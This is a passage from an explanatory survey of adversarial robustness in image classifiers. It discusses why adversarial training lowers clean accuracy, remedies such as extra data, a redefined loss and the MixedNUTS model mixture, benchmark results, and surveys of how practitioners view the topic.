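Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which any classifier that is right on every clean input is wrong on every attacked one. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches at intervals of ε, so every input lies within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

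Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images lie that close together. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, almost seven times the usual limit. Test images are at least 0.22 from every training image of another class. MNIST, a set of house-number photographs and a subset of ImageNet gave similar results, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

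If classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. If classes are 0.21 apart and an attacker changes an image by up to 0.1, the image stays within 0.1 of its own class and at least 0.11 from any other, so the label can't change.

The proof shows that overlapping classes don't cause the loss on these images, but it doesn't provide a way to learn the classifier, which requires knowledge of every possible member of each class. The distances also describe only images in the datasets. People saw some CIFAR-10 images as another class after a change of 8/255, which suggests that the gaps between classes would be smaller if every possible cat, dog and horse were included. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that networks may rely on weak features even where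 a perfect classifier exists, and would lose accuracy when robust training prevents this.

Yang and colleagues blame the loss of clean accuracy on current training methods, which generalise poorly. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, while an ordinary network reached 93.8% on the test images. They added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES with a weight of 3. Clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 46.6% to 49.0%. On the house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network with dropout. Part of the loss is therefore avoidable, though dropout recovered little of it on CIFAR-10.

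### More data, or a different definition

Extra data has recovered more of the lost accuracy. According to RobustBench, the 500,000 photographs that raised the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' largest network by almost nine points also raised its clean accuracy, from 85.29% to 91.10%. Much of the early loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 thus came from a shortage of data.

More data might not remove the cost altogether. The most robust CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench was trained with 50 million synthetic images, but its clean accuracy is only 75.22%. A WideResNet-28-10 trained without adversarial examples reaches 80.75% with far fewer weights.

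*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traces the conflict to the training objective. Suppose the right probability of "cat" is 90% for one picture and 60% for a slightly altered version. PGD training pushes the output for the altered version towards 90%. A model with the right probabilities therefore doesn't minimise the loss, and training favours one whose probabilities change too little between similar pictures.

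Pang and colleagues propose comparing a model's output for an altered image with the correct class probabilities for that altered image. A perfect model then has zero robust error, so by definition robustness and accuracy no longer conflict. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so Pang and colleagues keep the usual targets and replace the logarithmic loss with one based on squared differences.

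RobustBench lists their networks alongside others of the same design, also trained with a million synthetic images. The WideResNet-28-10 has 88.61% clean accuracy and 61.04% robust accuracy with the new loss, compared with 87.33% and 60.73% without it. For the WideResNet-70-16, clean accuracy is half a point higher with the new loss, but robust accuracy is almost a point lower. The theoretical objection to the usual loss is sound, but this correction has recovered only about a point of clean accuracy.

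### Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one

Another way to reduce the cost is to use two networks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine the output probabilities of an ordinary network g and an adversarially trained network h:

mix(x) = (1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

The robust network's weight, α, is at least one half. The ordinary network's output is first converted into a vote, with a probability of 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. The robust network then always determines the answer if its top class leads every other class by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.6, the required lead is 0.67. If the robust network gives "horse" 85% and "deer" 10%, the lead is 0.75, so the answer is "horse" even if an attack has fooled the ordinary network. If it gives "horse" 45% and "deer" 40%, the lead is only 0.05, and the ordinary network can change the answer to "deer".

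This works because robust networks are usually more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even when the right answers are for attacked images and the wrong ones are for clean images. MixedNUTS widens this gap in confidence by applying a formula with three adjustable numbers to the robust network's scores. A search over 1,000 images sets these numbers and α, and neither network needs further training.

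| Dataset | Ordinary network, clean | Robust network, clean / robust | Mixture, clean / robust | Share of clean gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 49% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 35% |

The mixture recovers a third to a half of the difference in clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, so a system can balance the two better than its robust network does alone. The robustness still comes from adversarial training, and some of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the extra data used to train the ordinary network.

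The all-or-nothing vote has no useful gradient, which could make the mixture look more robust than it is. Bai and colleagues therefore gave AutoAttack the gradients of a smooth version. On CIFAR-100, when the attack used only the transformed scores of the robust network, accuracy was 42.97%, and Square Attack fooled the mixture on 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. When the attack also used the untransformed scores, accuracy fell to 41.80%, and Square Attack fooled the mixture on no additional images. On RobustBench, the 69.71% they reported is still the lowest known robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 mixture.

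Running two networks takes more computation, about 25% more than the robust network alone on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet.

### Use in practice

Bai and colleagues say companies rarely deploy robust models, but they cite papers from 2018 and 2021 rather than a count of systems in use. Studies of practitioners have covered machine-learning security in general, so they can't show how many image classifiers rely on adversarial training.

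Yang and colleagues suggest that adoption is low partly because attacks are rare. A self-driving car meets ordinary street signs almost all the time, so its designer may prefer the network that reads those best. The leaderboard figures allow a rough estimate of how common attacks must be before adversarial training reduces the total number of mistakes. The estimate assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and that attackers stay within 8/255. The record CIFAR-10 network makes fewer mistakes than RobustBench's undefended one if attackers alter more than about 1.5% of images. For the 2017 network, the threshold is about 15%. The record network's threshold is about 7% when compared with the best undefended model, assuming that every attack on that model succeeds. Attacks may do far more harm than ordinary errors, which would lower all three thresholds.

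Practitioners mention other obstacles. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations. All considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to adversarial attacks. One respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". Many security analysts assumed standard machine-learning software already protected them, and some organisations left the problem to their service providers.

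In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), 13 of 15 practitioners mentioned a defence, but all 13 named conventional measures such as encryption or passwords. Many didn't know which techniques make a model harder to attack. One described criminals who exploited gaps in an AI system for fraud, probably without knowing that researchers have a name for it.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the number of defences in an organisation depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought an attack was. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) identified three main barriers: too little institutional motivation and training, difficulty in judging the risk, and organisational goals that put other work first. Lost accuracy may be one reason why other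 work takes priority, though the paper doesn't list it as a separate barrier.
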